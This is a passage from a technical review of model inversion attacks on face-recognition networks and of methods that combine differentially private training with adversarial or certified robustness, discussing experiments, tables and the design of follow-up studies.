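5. Show them to a separate classifier, the judge, which has learned to recognise the same people. The reconstruction rate is the share of faces that the judge assigns to the target.

The last step measures the attack's success and is not part of the attack.

In step 3, let g be the recogniser's gradient with respect to the pixels, and let J be the matrix that describes how the pixels change with z. The gradient with respect to z is then Jᵀg, which loses any part of g that is perpendicular to every change the generator can make. The attack can therefore exploit a recogniser's reliance on the shape of the eyes, but not its reliance on faint pixel patterns that the generator cannot produce.

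### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data. They distinguished robust features from non-robust ones. Robust features still help to predict the label after any change within the perturbation radius. Non-robust features help on unaltered images, but a small change can make them useless or misleading.

For example, suppose 10,000 pixels are on average one grey level brighter in one person's photographs than in everyone else's, and each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels. The total brightness of these pixels is then 10,000 grey levels higher on average in that person's photographs, with a standard deviation of only 1,000, so it identifies the person almost perfectly. An attacker can erase the difference by darkening each of these pixels by one grey level, which nobody would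 notice. The recogniser would also match an image that reproduced only this pattern to the person, even though the image would not resemble them.

Adversarial training discourages reliance on such patterns, so an inversion attack has to produce a more recognisable image. *Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble et al., 2019) reported this effect on CIFAR-10. The attack needed 3 steps to turn a grey image into one that an ordinary network classified as a bird, and 1,136 steps for an adversarially trained network. The ordinary network gave its image a score of 150, although real training images averaged 11. That image contained repeated, fractal-like patterns, while the image from the adversarially trained network showed a single recognisable bird.

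Images reconstructed from the robust network were also closer to the nearest training image, at an average ℓ₂ distance of 82 compared with 97 for an ordinary network of the same architecture. But the attacked network's own features determined which training image counted as nearest. The robust network also had higher training accuracy (99.7% compared with 95.7%), so robustness may not explain the whole difference.

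Mejia and colleagues acknowledge that they could not distinguish specific training images from trends in the data. The details they recovered look more like trends. Backgrounds that most images of a class share, such as water behind boats, reappeared in the reconstructions, while lettering on trucks was blurred.

### Three tests of the memorisation account

Many defences against inversion are based on the assumption that a network leaks because it retains too much information about its training images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, by Torp, Smith and Breuer, challenges this assumption with three tests on networks trained to recognise 530 celebrities.

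The first test uses the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) to measure statistical dependence between the input images and the outputs of the network's layers. A defence called BiDO penalises HSIC during training, but after the first block of layers HSIC was 73.7 with the defence and 71.7 without it. With different settings, BiDO reduced HSIC to between 1 and 9 after each of the first three blocks, but the attack's reconstruction rate was still 82%, compared with 88% for an undefended network.

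This result is good evidence against HSIC as a measure of leakage, but weaker evidence against the memorisation account. In the network with reduced HSIC, HSIC rose from 9 after the third block to 72 after the fourth. The fourth block uses only the third block's output, so it cannot add information about the image. HSIC therefore does not track how much information a layer retains.

In the second test, Torp and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so the network could fit them only by memorising individual photographs. It reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set and 0.1% on the test set, and inversion failed. The average distance between a reconstruction and the closest training photograph of its class, measured using another face recogniser's features, rose from 0.77 with correct labels to 1.25 with shuffled ones. However, a class with shuffled labels contains many different people,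 so there is no common face for the attack to find.

The third test deleted 97.8% of the pixels from every training image, always at the same positions. The resulting network had 91% test accuracy and a reconstruction rate of 59%. An undefended network whose training was stopped early, at 92% accuracy, had a rate of 63%. The attack therefore works even on a network that was never trained on whole faces. But the remaining 2.2% amounts to about 1,100 pixels per image, which is enough for the network to tell 530 people apart, and the generator can fill in the rest from what it learned from other faces.

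These tests show that fitting individual photographs is different from revealing a recognisable face. Information about the training data still matters, because an attack cannot recover a person's likeness from a network that has learned nothing about that person.

### Leakage and robust accuracy

Torp and colleagues propose that successful defences instead work by shifting the network towards non-robust features. They compared undefended networks with networks that used one of three defences: BiDO; MID, which limits the information that passes through a late layer; and TL-DMI, which keeps the early layers fixed after pre-training on public data. The table shows results for one architecture, ResNet-152, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0005.

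| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Reconstruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 84.7% | 78.0% |
| MID | 95.0% | 77.0% | 39.1% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 0% | 19.0% |

Across 18 networks, two architectures and two face datasets, a regression on ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy at three radii predicted the reconstruction rate with a pseudo-R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. Ordinary accuracy barely improved the fit once the regression included robust accuracy.

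The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the regression estimates five coefficients from 18 networks. With a second inversion attack, the pseudo-R² fell to 0.84, and an ordinary linear regression gave an adjusted R² of 0.63. As the researchers had expected, the relationship was also unclear among defences that obstruct the attack's gradients.

The radii are also unusually small. At 8/255, practically every network had a robust accuracy of zero, so the regression used radii of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001. Even the largest of these is less than one grey level, which is too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image. The regression therefore describes fine differences in input sensitivity among networks that are all easy to fool at standard radii.

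### Training towards non-robust features

A correlation cannot show whether non-robust features cause the lower leakage, so Torp and colleagues designed a training method to increase reliance on them. Their anti-adversarial training takes a photograph x of one person, picks another person at random, and uses PGD to find a tiny change that makes the current network recognise the second person. Ordinary adversarial training would teach the network to ignore such a change. This method teaches the network to follow it, by giving the altered photograph the second person's label. The total loss is

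loss(x, true label) + λ · loss(x + change, second person's label),

where λ sets the strength of the second term. The first term keeps the network accurate on unaltered photographs.

The researchers trained ten networks and randomly assigned five to the new method, with λ = 0.04. The average reconstruction rate was 84% for the ordinary networks and 6.5% for those trained with the new method. In the main experiments, a network trained this way kept 93.9% ordinary accuracy, but its robust accuracy was only 12% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.00001, about a four-hundredth of a grey level. An undefended network had 96% robust accuracy at the same radius.

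The random assignment shows that the training method caused the reduction, but not how. The method might remove recognisable features, or it might leave them and give the attack misleading gradients, as in the gradient masking described earlier. Results from a smaller network trained on CelebA also complicate the explanation. The network had no robust accuracy at a radius of 0.0005, but the second inversion attack still reached a reconstruction rate of 78%, compared with 91% without the defence.

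### Stronger attacks and a different judge

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) tests whether low reconstruction rates reflect private networks or weak attacks. It covers 13 training conditions: nine defences, no defence, adversarial training at two radii, and MixUp, which trains on blends of two images.

They made the attack's steps ten times larger and tried two other loss functions. One was cross-entropy, whose gradient with respect to the target class's score is p − 1, where p is that class's probability. At p = 0.999 the gradient is only −0.001, so the attack nearly stops. The other replaces the 1 with about 1.05, which gives a gradient of −0.051 at the same p and keeps the attack moving.

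On the FaceScrub dataset with ResNet-152, the best attack for each network multiplied the reconstruction rate by 1.16 to 6.59, except on the network with anti-adversarial training, where the rate stayed at 5.8%. The largest increase, from 10.5% to 69.2%, was for NegLS, a defence that makes the network overconfident. Much of its apparent privacy had come from the attack's failure to make progress. The same changes improved a second inversion attack on only 3 of the 13 networks, so they are not a general measure of the worst case.

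Smith and colleagues also scored the reconstructions with a second judge, trained adversarially. On real FaceScrub photographs, the standard judge is 96.9% accurate and the robust one is 93.3% accurate. The table shows reconstruction rates under the original attack and under the strongest of the three versions for each judge. Trap-MID is a defence that plants a decoy pattern for the attack to find.

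| Training | Original attack, standard judge | Original attack, robust judge | Strongest attack, standard judge | Strongest attack, robust judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 46.3% | 96.9% | 76.4% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 6.9% | 69.2% | 47.6% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 23.2% | 87.3% | 65.5% |
| Anti-adversarial | 5.8% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Adversarial, r = 0.01 in ℓ∞ | 67.6% | 93.4% | 84.2% | 97.0% |
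| Adversarial, r = 0.031 in ℓ∞ | 43.0% | 90.1% | 63.2% | 96.0% |

Measured with the standard judge, an adversarially trained network leaks less than an undefended one, but measured with the robust judge, it leaks more. For the network trained at the larger radius, the same images score 43.0% with the standard judge and 90.1% with the robust judge.

A judge can wrongly accept or reject a reconstruction. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) points out that inversion can produce an image that the attacked network assigns to the target although it looks like someone else. Such an image is a kind of adversarial example, and a standard judge that relies on similar non-robust features may count it as a success. Smith and colleagues add that a standard judge may miss facial structure that a person would recognise. But a robust judge may be biased towards images from networks trained in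 the same way, so the researchers treat neither judge as ground truth. Asking people to identify the faces would be more direct, but both 2026 studies base their reconstruction rates on classifiers.

### How well robustness predicts reconstruction

Smith and colleagues conclude, partly from several regressions, that the relationship between robustness and leakage applies well beyond the original three defences. The wider set in the table consists of 32 networks with other defences, MixUp or adversarial training.

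| Source of the coefficients | Attack | Judge | Networks predicted | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | Original | Standard | The 18 used for fitting | 0.952 |
| First study, unchanged | Original | Standard | Wider set | 0.317 |
| New fit to 16 networks | Original | Standard | Wider set | 0.598 |
| New fit to 16 networks | Strongest | Standard | Wider set | 0.655 |
| New fit to 16 networks | Original | Robust | Wider set | 0.701 |
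| New fit to 16 networks | Strongest | Robust | Wider set | 0.740 |

Better measurement therefore accounts for the improvement from 0.598 to 0.740. The rise from 0.317 to 0.598 comes from fitting new coefficients to a slightly different set of undefended, BiDO, MID and TL-DMI networks. The coefficients' strong dependence on the choice of networks is a reason for caution. Eight of the 32 predicted networks had adversarial training, so the robust judge's high scores for such networks also help the prediction.

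The new coefficients do not fit the theory neatly either. In the best regression, higher robust accuracy at the smallest radius predicts less leakage, the opposite of the first study's result. Smith and colleagues left anti-adversarial training out of this regression because it deliberately manipulates robustness. Their published formula predicts a reconstruction rate of 71% for the anti-adversarially trained ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, but the actual rate was 4%. The formula has to extrapolate here, since none of the 16 networks was so fragile at the smallest radius, but this is the network that should illustrate the theory best. A regression that included such networks had a pseudo-R² of 0.77, but no networks were held out for testing.

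One possible link between robustness and leakage involves the generator. Smith and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely a network's gradient aligns with changes the generator can make. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, the average alignment was 0.42 after adversarial training at the smaller radius, 0.14 without a defence and 0.02 after anti-adversarial training. However, on the wider set, alignment predicted leakage with a pseudo-R² of 0.085, much less well than robustness did.

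The evidence makes a link between robust features and this type of inversion plausible, but the experiments are narrow. The same three people wrote both 2026 studies, and the second reused many trained networks from the first. The regressions cover only face recognisers that were pre-trained on ImageNet and used a few closely related architectures. The anti-adversarial experiment provides the strongest support, because the reconstruction rate stayed low under the adapted versions of the original attack and with both judges.

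### A person's likeness and a single record

Neither 2026 study trained a network with differential privacy, so their results do not show how leakage varies with ε. Inversion also tries to recover what a class's photographs have in common, whereas differential privacy limits the influence of any one record.

The network with shuffled labels protects class likenesses well but individual records very badly. Inversion could not recover a face from it, but an attacker who knew a photograph's assigned label could test membership by checking whether the network reproduced that label. This test would identify 99.6% of members and wrongly flag about 0.1% of non-members.

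Conversely, a network could meet a strict privacy budget for every photograph and still reveal what a person looks like, because the guarantee weakens when many photographs show the same person. In the CelebA experiments, networks trained on about 22 photographs of each person. At ε = 1 per photograph, the group privacy factor for all 22 is e²², or about 3.6 billion.

If the privacy budget covered all of a person's photographs together, a small budget would prevent a face recogniser from recognising that person reliably. Suppose a network chooses among 530 people and recognises one woman 95% of the time. If it had been trained on someone else's photographs in place of all of hers, it would give her the same label only by chance, about once in 530 tries. The privacy inequality then requires e^ε to be at least 0.95 × 530, or about 500, so ε must be above 6 if δ is negligible.

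A trade-off between robustness and class likeness therefore neither confirms nor refutes a link between robustness and ε. The harm a likeness does depends on what the classes are. In a face recogniser each class is a person, so a good likeness exposes that person. The hospital's malignant class combines many patients, so a picture of a typical malignant mole need not reveal whether Anna was one of them.

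## Training for privacy and robustness together

Most of the studies so far trained a network for one property and then measured the other. A developer can instead train for both. Bu and Zhang did so on CIFAR-10 by tuning only the settings of private training, but their network had no certified radius. Other methods combine private training with adversarial examples, noisy copies of the data or limits on the weights.

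### Adversarial training inside DP-SGD

Adding adversarial training to DP-SGD requires only one change. For each record in the batch, the training algorithm runs PGD to find an adversarial example within the perturbation radius, then computes the weight gradient on that example instead of the original. It then clips each record's gradient and adds noise once to the sum, as in standard DP-SGD.

Training on adversarial examples doesn't change the privacy budget. The adversarial version of Anna's photograph depends only on her record, the current weights and perhaps some random numbers, and the current weights are already private. Whichever adversarial example PGD produces, her record adds a vector of length at most C to the sum. The accounting also allows each step to depend on the results of earlier steps, so the adversarial examples can change in every epoch.

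The argument fails if one record can influence another record's gradient. Batch normalisation, a common network layer, rescales each image's internal values by the mean and spread of the whole batch. Replacing Anna's photograph then changes every gradient in a batch of B records, and clipping limits the total change only to 2BC. Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023) point out in *DP-SGD Without Clipping* that these layers also leak private data by storing running averages of it.

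Extra copies of a record can also make the privacy accounting wrong. Suppose training makes four altered copies of each photograph and treats all five versions as separate records. Anna's photograph can then change the sum of gradients by up to 5C, so the true noise multiplier is a fifth of the stated one. Averaging the five gradients before clipping limits her contribution to at most C.

The main drawback of training for both is the extra computation, since a ten-step PGD attack needs ten additional gradient calculations for every record at every training step. Clipping may also remove more of the useful signal, because a fixed clipping norm cuts more from gradients if robust training makes them longer. He et al. found that robust accuracy rises with the ratio of gradient length in adversarial training to that in ordinary training.

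### What DP-Adv loses

Bu, Li and Zhao proposed this combination in 2021 under the name DP-Adv. Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, tested it on small convolutional networks. They used a privacy budget of ε = 1 and a perturbation radius of 0.25 for MNIST, ε = 1 and a radius of 0.15 for Fashion-MNIST, and ε = 3 and a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They do not state the norm, but these radii are typical of ℓ∞ attacks.

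| Training | Measure | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD only | No attack | 94.7% | 81.9% | 54.6% |
| Adversarial only | No attack | 99.1% | 85.7% | 66.0% |
| Adversarial only | Under attack | 94.6% | 76.7% | 33.7% |
| DP-Adv | No attack | 94.7% | 72.5% | 43.1% |
| DP-Adv | Under attack | 73.2% | 47.0% | 24.4% |

Adding privacy to adversarial training lowered robust accuracy by 21 points on MNIST, 30 on Fashion-MNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 loss comes from lower ordinary accuracy, since 57% of the private (DP-Adv) network's correct answers survived the attack, compared with 51% of the non-private network's. On MNIST, the private network's correct answers were easier to overturn, with 77% surviving compared with 95% for the non-private network. The table has no attack results for DP-SGD alone, so it does not show how much robustness adversarial training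 added to a private network.

Thakkar and colleagues doubt that DP-Adv has a formal privacy guarantee, because it creates adversarial examples without privacy noise and uses many versions of each record during training. Neither point appears to invalidate the guarantee, since each version depends on one record and the current weights, and the accounting counts the privacy loss from every training step. However, the justification they attribute to DP-Adv, that pre-processing cannot affect privacy, is too broad. Pre-processing that mixed several records would invalidate the argument, just as batch normalisation does.

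They also ran a confidence-threshold membership attack. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy against DP-Adv was about 50%, no better than guessing, while its success against the network with adversarial training alone rose throughout training. To check whether many versions of one record leak more, they repeated the attack on each class, where it was 50% to 52% accurate. This doesn't test their concern directly, because a class contains thousands of different records. Average accuracy could also miss a few badly exposed people, as with the early attacks on robust networks.

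### Using the same noise for both guarantees

DP-Adv does not provide a certified radius. An older line of work obtains one by keeping noise in the network during prediction, as PixelDP does. In *Heterogeneous Gaussian Mechanism*, Phan, Vu and colleagues (2019) add Gaussian noise to the first hidden layer and derive a robustness bound from it. They also extend the usual formula for Gaussian noise to privacy budgets above ε = 1 and let the noise vary across coordinates.

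Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, take this further with a method called StoBatch:

1. Add Laplace noise to every training image once, before training.
2. Train an autoencoder on the noisy images, with more noise in its hidden layer.
3. Create adversarial examples from the noisy images, so that this step never touches the originals.
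4. At prediction time, add noise to the input and the hidden layer again, and combine the robustness that each noise source provides into one certificate.

Noise normally has to be calibrated separately for privacy and robustness, but noise large enough to hide a whole training image also hides a small change to an image. The reverse does not hold, so StoBatch's protection for a whole record may be much weaker than stated. Its privacy budget for the noisy images equals one divided by the scale of the Laplace noise, which is correct for two images whose pixels differ by a total of 1. With pixels between −1 and 1, replacing an MNIST digit can change the pixels by a total of up to 1,568.

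### DP-CERT: noisy copies and smoothing

*Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) presents DP-CERT, a method that uses separate noise for privacy and robustness. DP-CERT trains on each original image and on copies with Gaussian pixel noise. It averages the gradients from all versions of an image, clips the average once and adds the usual privacy noise. After training, randomised smoothing certifies each prediction. Smoothing uses only the finished weights and the new input, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

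The noisy copies prepare the network for smoothing, which works only if the network can classify noisy images. The table shows the share of test images that each network classified correctly and certified at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.25. The smoothing noise has a standard deviation of s = 0.25, and every private network has ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The CIFAR-10 networks started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet.

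| Training | MNIST, certified | Fashion-MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-private | 83.6% | 55.5% | 9.5% | 94.8% |
| DP-SGD | 88.3% | 53.2% | 3.3% | 89.7% |
| DP-CERT, Gaussian copies | 95.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% | 87.6% |
| DP-CERT, adversarial copies | 96.0% | 75.9% | 44.3% | 87.9% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD alone does not give strong certified robustness. The non-private network also does badly, and on MNIST it certifies less than the DP-SGD network. Neither network trained on noisy images, so their poor results reflect smoothing more than privacy. With s = 0.5, both certify just under 10% of CIFAR-10 images, about what a network would score by giving every noisy image the same label.

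The comparison also leaves out a non-private network trained with Gaussian copies, which would show how much privacy reduces certified accuracy. The ordinary accuracies are for networks without smoothing, so the smoothed classifier that a clinic would use for DP-CERT's certificates may not be 87.6% accurate.

With more noise at prediction time, a model can be certified against larger changes, but its results at small radii get worse. When the noise level s rises from 0.25 to 1, the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 increases from 0.25 to 0.30, while the share certified at a radius of 0.25 falls from 42% to 25%. The number of noisy copies hardly matters, so Wu and colleagues recommend using few. They advise against adversarial copies because these add a lot of computation for little or no benefit.

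To see why some private networks can be certified on more inputs, Wu and colleagues measured each network's sensitivity around each test image. Their measure, the local Lipschitz constant, is the largest ratio of the change in the network's last hidden layer to the change in the input within a small region around the image. Images with larger constants generally had smaller certified radii. DP-SGD left some MNIST images with very large input gradients. Wu and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which reduces the influence of hard examples, so the network may never learn them well. DP-CERT left fewer images with high sensitivity.

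These measurements help explain the results but do not certify robustness. PGD searches for the largest ratio and may miss it. One version of DP-CERT, which penalises differences between the outputs on original and noisy images, had the smallest local Lipschitz constants but the largest input gradients. Its certified accuracy was still close to that of the other versions.

On CIFAR-10, with the same privacy budget, DP-CERT certified up to 2.5 times as many images as TransDenoiser, the best earlier method. TransDenoiser had beaten the 2019 method of Phan, Vu and colleagues by less than 40%. Wu and colleagues took the earlier results from another paper and used a different pre-trained network, so part of the improvement may come from the network.

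### Penalising memorisation without a privacy guarantee

*DeMem* starts from the claim that differential privacy makes adversarial training practically unusable. In its experiments, adding DP-SGD to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced ordinary accuracy from 81.3% to 38.6% and robust accuracy from 36.0% to 23.9%. On CIFAR-100, the results table shows ordinary accuracy falling from 50.9% to 31.3%, but the abstract gives 20.35%.

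This baseline had almost no formal privacy. Its noise multiplier was 0.05, so one record could shift the noisy sum by 20 standard deviations of the noise. A single step that used Anna's photograph would give an ε of roughly 280 at δ = 10⁻⁵. DP-Adv reached slightly higher accuracy than this baseline on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, with and without an attack, although the networks and possibly the attacks differed. The collapse may therefore be due more to clipping, the architecture or the training settings than to the amount of noise that privacy requires.

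As an alternative, *DeMem*'s researchers penalise the variance of the losses within a batch. They chose this penalty because records that a network memorises tend to have high losses, with a rank correlation of 0.50 on training records and 0.78 on test records. The total loss is the average loss plus λ times the variance. Differentiating it shows that each record's gradient has the weight

1 + 2λ · (the record's loss − the average loss in the batch).

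At λ = 0.2, a record whose loss is 2 above the average has a weight of 1.8, and one whose loss is 1 below has a weight of 0.6. The researchers expected the penalty to reduce memorisation of high-loss records, but the formula gives those records more weight in training. The privacy benefit may instead come from keeping the losses on easily fitted records from becoming very small. The weight also depends on the other records in the batch, so a developer could not add the penalty to DP-SGD without new privacy accounting.

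The table gives results for two types of adversarial training. Leakage is the share of members that LiRA identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Dataset and training | Robust accuracy | Members identified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial | 36.0% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard with penalty | 35.0% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 44.4% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with penalty | 42.9% | 8.5% |
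| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial | 15.8% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-100, standard with penalty | 15.6% | 64.7% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 18.9% | 52.6% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES with penalty | 16.8% | 47.8% |

The penalty noticeably reduces leakage on CIFAR-10, with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, LiRA still identifies about half or more of the members. In the earlier LiRA study, AWP, the adversarial training method that also makes networks tolerate weight changes, did better on both measures for CIFAR-100, even though it has no term designed for privacy.

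### Limiting the sensitivity of every layer

Lipschitz-constrained networks limit sensitivity by construction. The 2025 paper *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* distinguishes a limit on how fast the output changes with the input from a limit on how fast it changes with the weights, and links the input limit to robustness. DP-SGD needs a limit on the gradient with respect to the weights. Béthune and colleagues show that the same constraint on each layer can provide both the input limit and this gradient limit.

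Consider a network of D fully connected layers without intercepts, in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Suppose every input has length at most X, and the loss changes at most ℓ times as fast as the network's scores. For any one layer:

1. The values entering the layer have length at most X, because no earlier layer can stretch them.
2. The gradient that returns from the loss has length at most ℓ, because no later layer can amplify it.
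3. The gradient with respect to the layer's weights is the product of these two vectors, so its length is at most ℓX.

Combining the gradients of the D layers by the Pythagorean theorem gives a total length of at most ℓX√D. With four layers, X = 10 and ℓ = √2, the limit is about 28. Training can therefore add noise in proportion to this limit without clipping any record's gradient. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of these networks, emphasises that developers know the limit before seeing any data.

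The noise can push a layer past its sensitivity limit, so each training step ends by shrinking any weight matrix that stretches some input. This correction uses only weights that are already private, so it uses no additional privacy budget. Every network that training can produce then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which the privacy definition alone does not require. If the highest score exceeds the next by a margin m, no change to the input with ℓ₂ norm below m/√2 can alter the prediction. Computing this certificate takes one run of the network, and unlike a certificate from smoothing, it holds with certainty.

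The robustness comes from the limit on the layers, not from the privacy noise. Béthune and colleagues also trained such networks with ordinary DP-SGD and clipping, and the same certificate would apply to them.

### How much accuracy the limits cost

Béthune and colleagues trained constrained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 at ε = 20 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They varied the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the network converts them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.01, a margin of 0.05 between two classes already gives 99% confidence, so widening it further barely lowers the training loss. At a higher temperature, widening the margin lowers the loss more. *LiST* (2026), which studies constrained networks for robustness, likewise notes that temperature implicitly changes the Lipschitz constant.

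| Temperature | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 1/255 | Certified at 4/255 | Certified at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47.4% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.22 | 44.4% | 39.1% | 24.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.74 | 38.4% | 36.4% | 30.9% | 13.0% |
| 5.40 | 32.5% | 31.4% | 28.8% | 19.7% |

All these networks have the same privacy budget, but their robustness differs widely. Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.22 lowers ordinary accuracy by three points and raises certified accuracy at 1/255 from 6% to 39%. Membership attacks did best against the least and the most robust networks, and no better than chance against one in between, so leakage neither rose nor fell steadily as certified robustness increased.

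The results are still far from useful for a hospital. An ε of 20 allows a factor of about 485 million in the privacy inequality, and the largest ℓ₂ radius, 16/255, is only about 0.063. DP-CERT certified 42% at four times that radius with a much smaller ε, but it used pre-trained weights.

Accuracy is low partly because the gradient limit describes a worst case. In the best CIFAR-10 architecture, actual gradients reached 30% to 50% of the limit in the last layer but less than 10% in some earlier ones, so training added more noise than those gradients required. If each of 20 layers could stretch distances by 10%, the limit on the first layer's gradient would grow about sixfold, because that gradient passes back through the 19 later layers. If each layer shrank distances by 10%, only about an eighth of the signal would get through. Béthune and colleagues therefore favour layers that preserve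 length almost exactly.

On simpler data, the constraint can have little effect on predictive performance. On nine tabular datasets at ε = 1, the constrained networks ranked positive cases above negative ones about as well as DP-SGD on most tasks, clearly worse on one and better on another. They also trained faster on all nine, taking 80 seconds instead of 820 on a census dataset.

Pre-training is harder to combine with this approach. Béthune and colleagues found no pre-trained image network that satisfied the constraint. They could attach constrained layers to an ordinary pre-trained network and train only those layers privately, but the certificate would then cover changes in the network's features, not in the pixels.

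*StraightDP* (2026) adapts the idea to transformers that generate data. Standard attention, which combines information from different positions, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the method limits the size of the values inside the network instead. This improves private training, and the benefit grows with the noise. But values of limited size can still change quickly when the input changes. For example, the sine rule's output always lies between −1 and 1, yet tiny input changes reverse its sign.

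### Comparing the methods

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, the only dataset with results for all of them. "Non-private" means an ordinary network, and "robust only" means one with adversarial training but no privacy method.

| Method | Formal privacy | Formal robustness | Starting weights | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoBatch | Stated, but open to question | Yes, from noise in the network | Not compared here | Certifies fewer images than DP-CERT |
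| DP-Adv | Yes, ε = 3 | No | Small network | Ordinary accuracy 66% → 43% from robust only |
| DP-CERT | Yes, ε = 3 | Yes, by smoothing | Pre-trained on ImageNet | Ordinary accuracy 95% → 88% from non-private |
| *DeMem* | No | No | Larger network | Ordinary accuracy 81% → 80% from robust only |
| Constrained layers | Yes, but ε = 20 | Yes, from layer limits | From scratch | Ordinary accuracy 47% → 33% for the largest certified radii |

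DP-CERT has the strongest results among the methods with both guarantees, but its privacy budget covers only the images used for fine-tuning. Its 42% certified accuracy may also depend on how closely those images resemble the public photographs used for pre-training. A hospital could use DP-CERT if a suitable public network exists for its images. Every clinic that downloads the weights would have to run the network on many noisy copies of each photograph to certify it, whereas a network with constrained layers would need only one run.

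## Measurements that would test the link

Methods such as DP-CERT add a separate source of robustness to private training, so their results don't show why DP-SGD alone made networks more robust in some experiments and less robust in others. Those experiments changed several settings at once, so most of the results fit more than one explanation. A better experiment would use comparisons for which the explanations predict different results.

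### Four explanations

One explanation is that privacy itself improves robustness. If so, it must work by making the network depend less on individual records, and leakage should fall as robustness rises. A lower ε alone cannot explain the effect, because ε can differ between runs that train the same way. Suppose no gradient in training is longer than 10, so clipping has no effect at C = 10 or C = 20. A run with C = 10 and σ = 1 and a run with C = 20 and σ = 0.5 both add noise with a standard deviation of 10, so they produce the same networks with the same probabilities. The second run still has a larger ε, because ε must account for possible records with gradients of length 20.

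Another explanation is that clipping improves robustness, as in Bu and Zhang's linear model. They also trained that model with clipping but no noise, and report that it could be at least as robust as an ordinarily trained model.

The noise added in private training may itself reduce robustness. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* suggests that this noise increases the norm of the weights and makes the network learn patterns unrelated to the class.

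A common cause, such as small training steps, short weight vectors or public pre-training, might explain the differences. Unfinished training might also explain them, since Cresswell argues that clipping and noise slow convergence and leave decision boundaries less smooth.

The table gives each explanation's predictions. The first three prediction columns compare the private network with one trained ordinarily or with less noise. The last column compares it with an ordinary network that has the same step size, weight length, training loss and starting features.

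| Explanation | More noise, C and η fixed | Clipping without noise | Noise without clipping | Matched ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy helps | More robust | More robust only if leakage falls | More robust only if leakage falls | Less robust than the private one |
| Clipping helps | No gain | More robust | No gain | Less robust than the private one |
| Noise harms | Less robust | No loss | Less robust | More robust than the private one |
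| Common cause | Change disappears after matching | Change disappears after matching | Change disappears after matching | As robust as the private one |

More than one explanation can be true, and their effects can cancel out. If clipping added four points of robust accuracy and noise removed four, comparing DP-SGD with ordinary training would show no difference.

### Choosing the training runs

The main experiment would compare ordinary training, clipping only, noise only, and both together (DP-SGD), all on the same data. The noise-only runs should use the same noise standard deviation, σC, as the DP-SGD runs, although without clipping they generally have no finite ε. Boenisch and colleagues ran all of these except noise only on MNIST, while Kulynych, Yang and colleagues added noise without clipping to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Because the datasets and training methods differ, the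 two sets of results cannot be combined into one comparison.

Each kind should start both from random weights and from public features. An effect that appears only with fixed public features, where training adds noise to just one layer, would be weak evidence about networks trained from scratch.

The experiment should vary the noise multiplier σ with the clipping norm C and learning rate η fixed, so that any change in robustness comes from the noise. It should then repeat the sweep with C and η retuned at every σ, to show what a competent developer could achieve at that privacy budget. Retuning should be done once for ordinary accuracy and once for robust accuracy, with the same number of attempts for every training method.

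The networks also need to be matched on their accuracy on unattacked images. If the private network is 90% accurate and the ordinary one 94%, the researcher can compare the private network with an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary one that was 90% accurate. However, the earlier checkpoint has had fewer training steps, which may also affect robustness. It also helps to report robust accuracy on only the test images that every network classifies correctly without an attack.

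Tuning would use part of a hospital's privacy budget. If the hospital trains 20 networks on patient records at ε = 2 each and publishes the best, its choice of network also depends on the records. Adding up the budgets gives ε = 40. Tighter accounting gives a smaller total, but the hospital still cannot report ε = 2. Choosing settings by robust accuracy also uses privacy budget if the validation images are private. The hospital could avoid this by tuning on public images if they resemble its own closely enough. An experiment on CIFAR-10 puts nobody's privacy at risk, but it should still report how much privacy budget its tuning would have used if the data were private.

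### How many seeds

Networks trained with identical settings differ because of their random starting weights, batches and noise. Suppose robust accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number of seeds per setting is

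2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2² / 3² ≈ 7.

The formula treats the standard deviation as known. A t-test, which estimates it from the same few runs, needs nine seeds per setting. Comparing every pair of the four kinds of training, with a correction for the six comparisons, raises this to about 13. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take more than 60.

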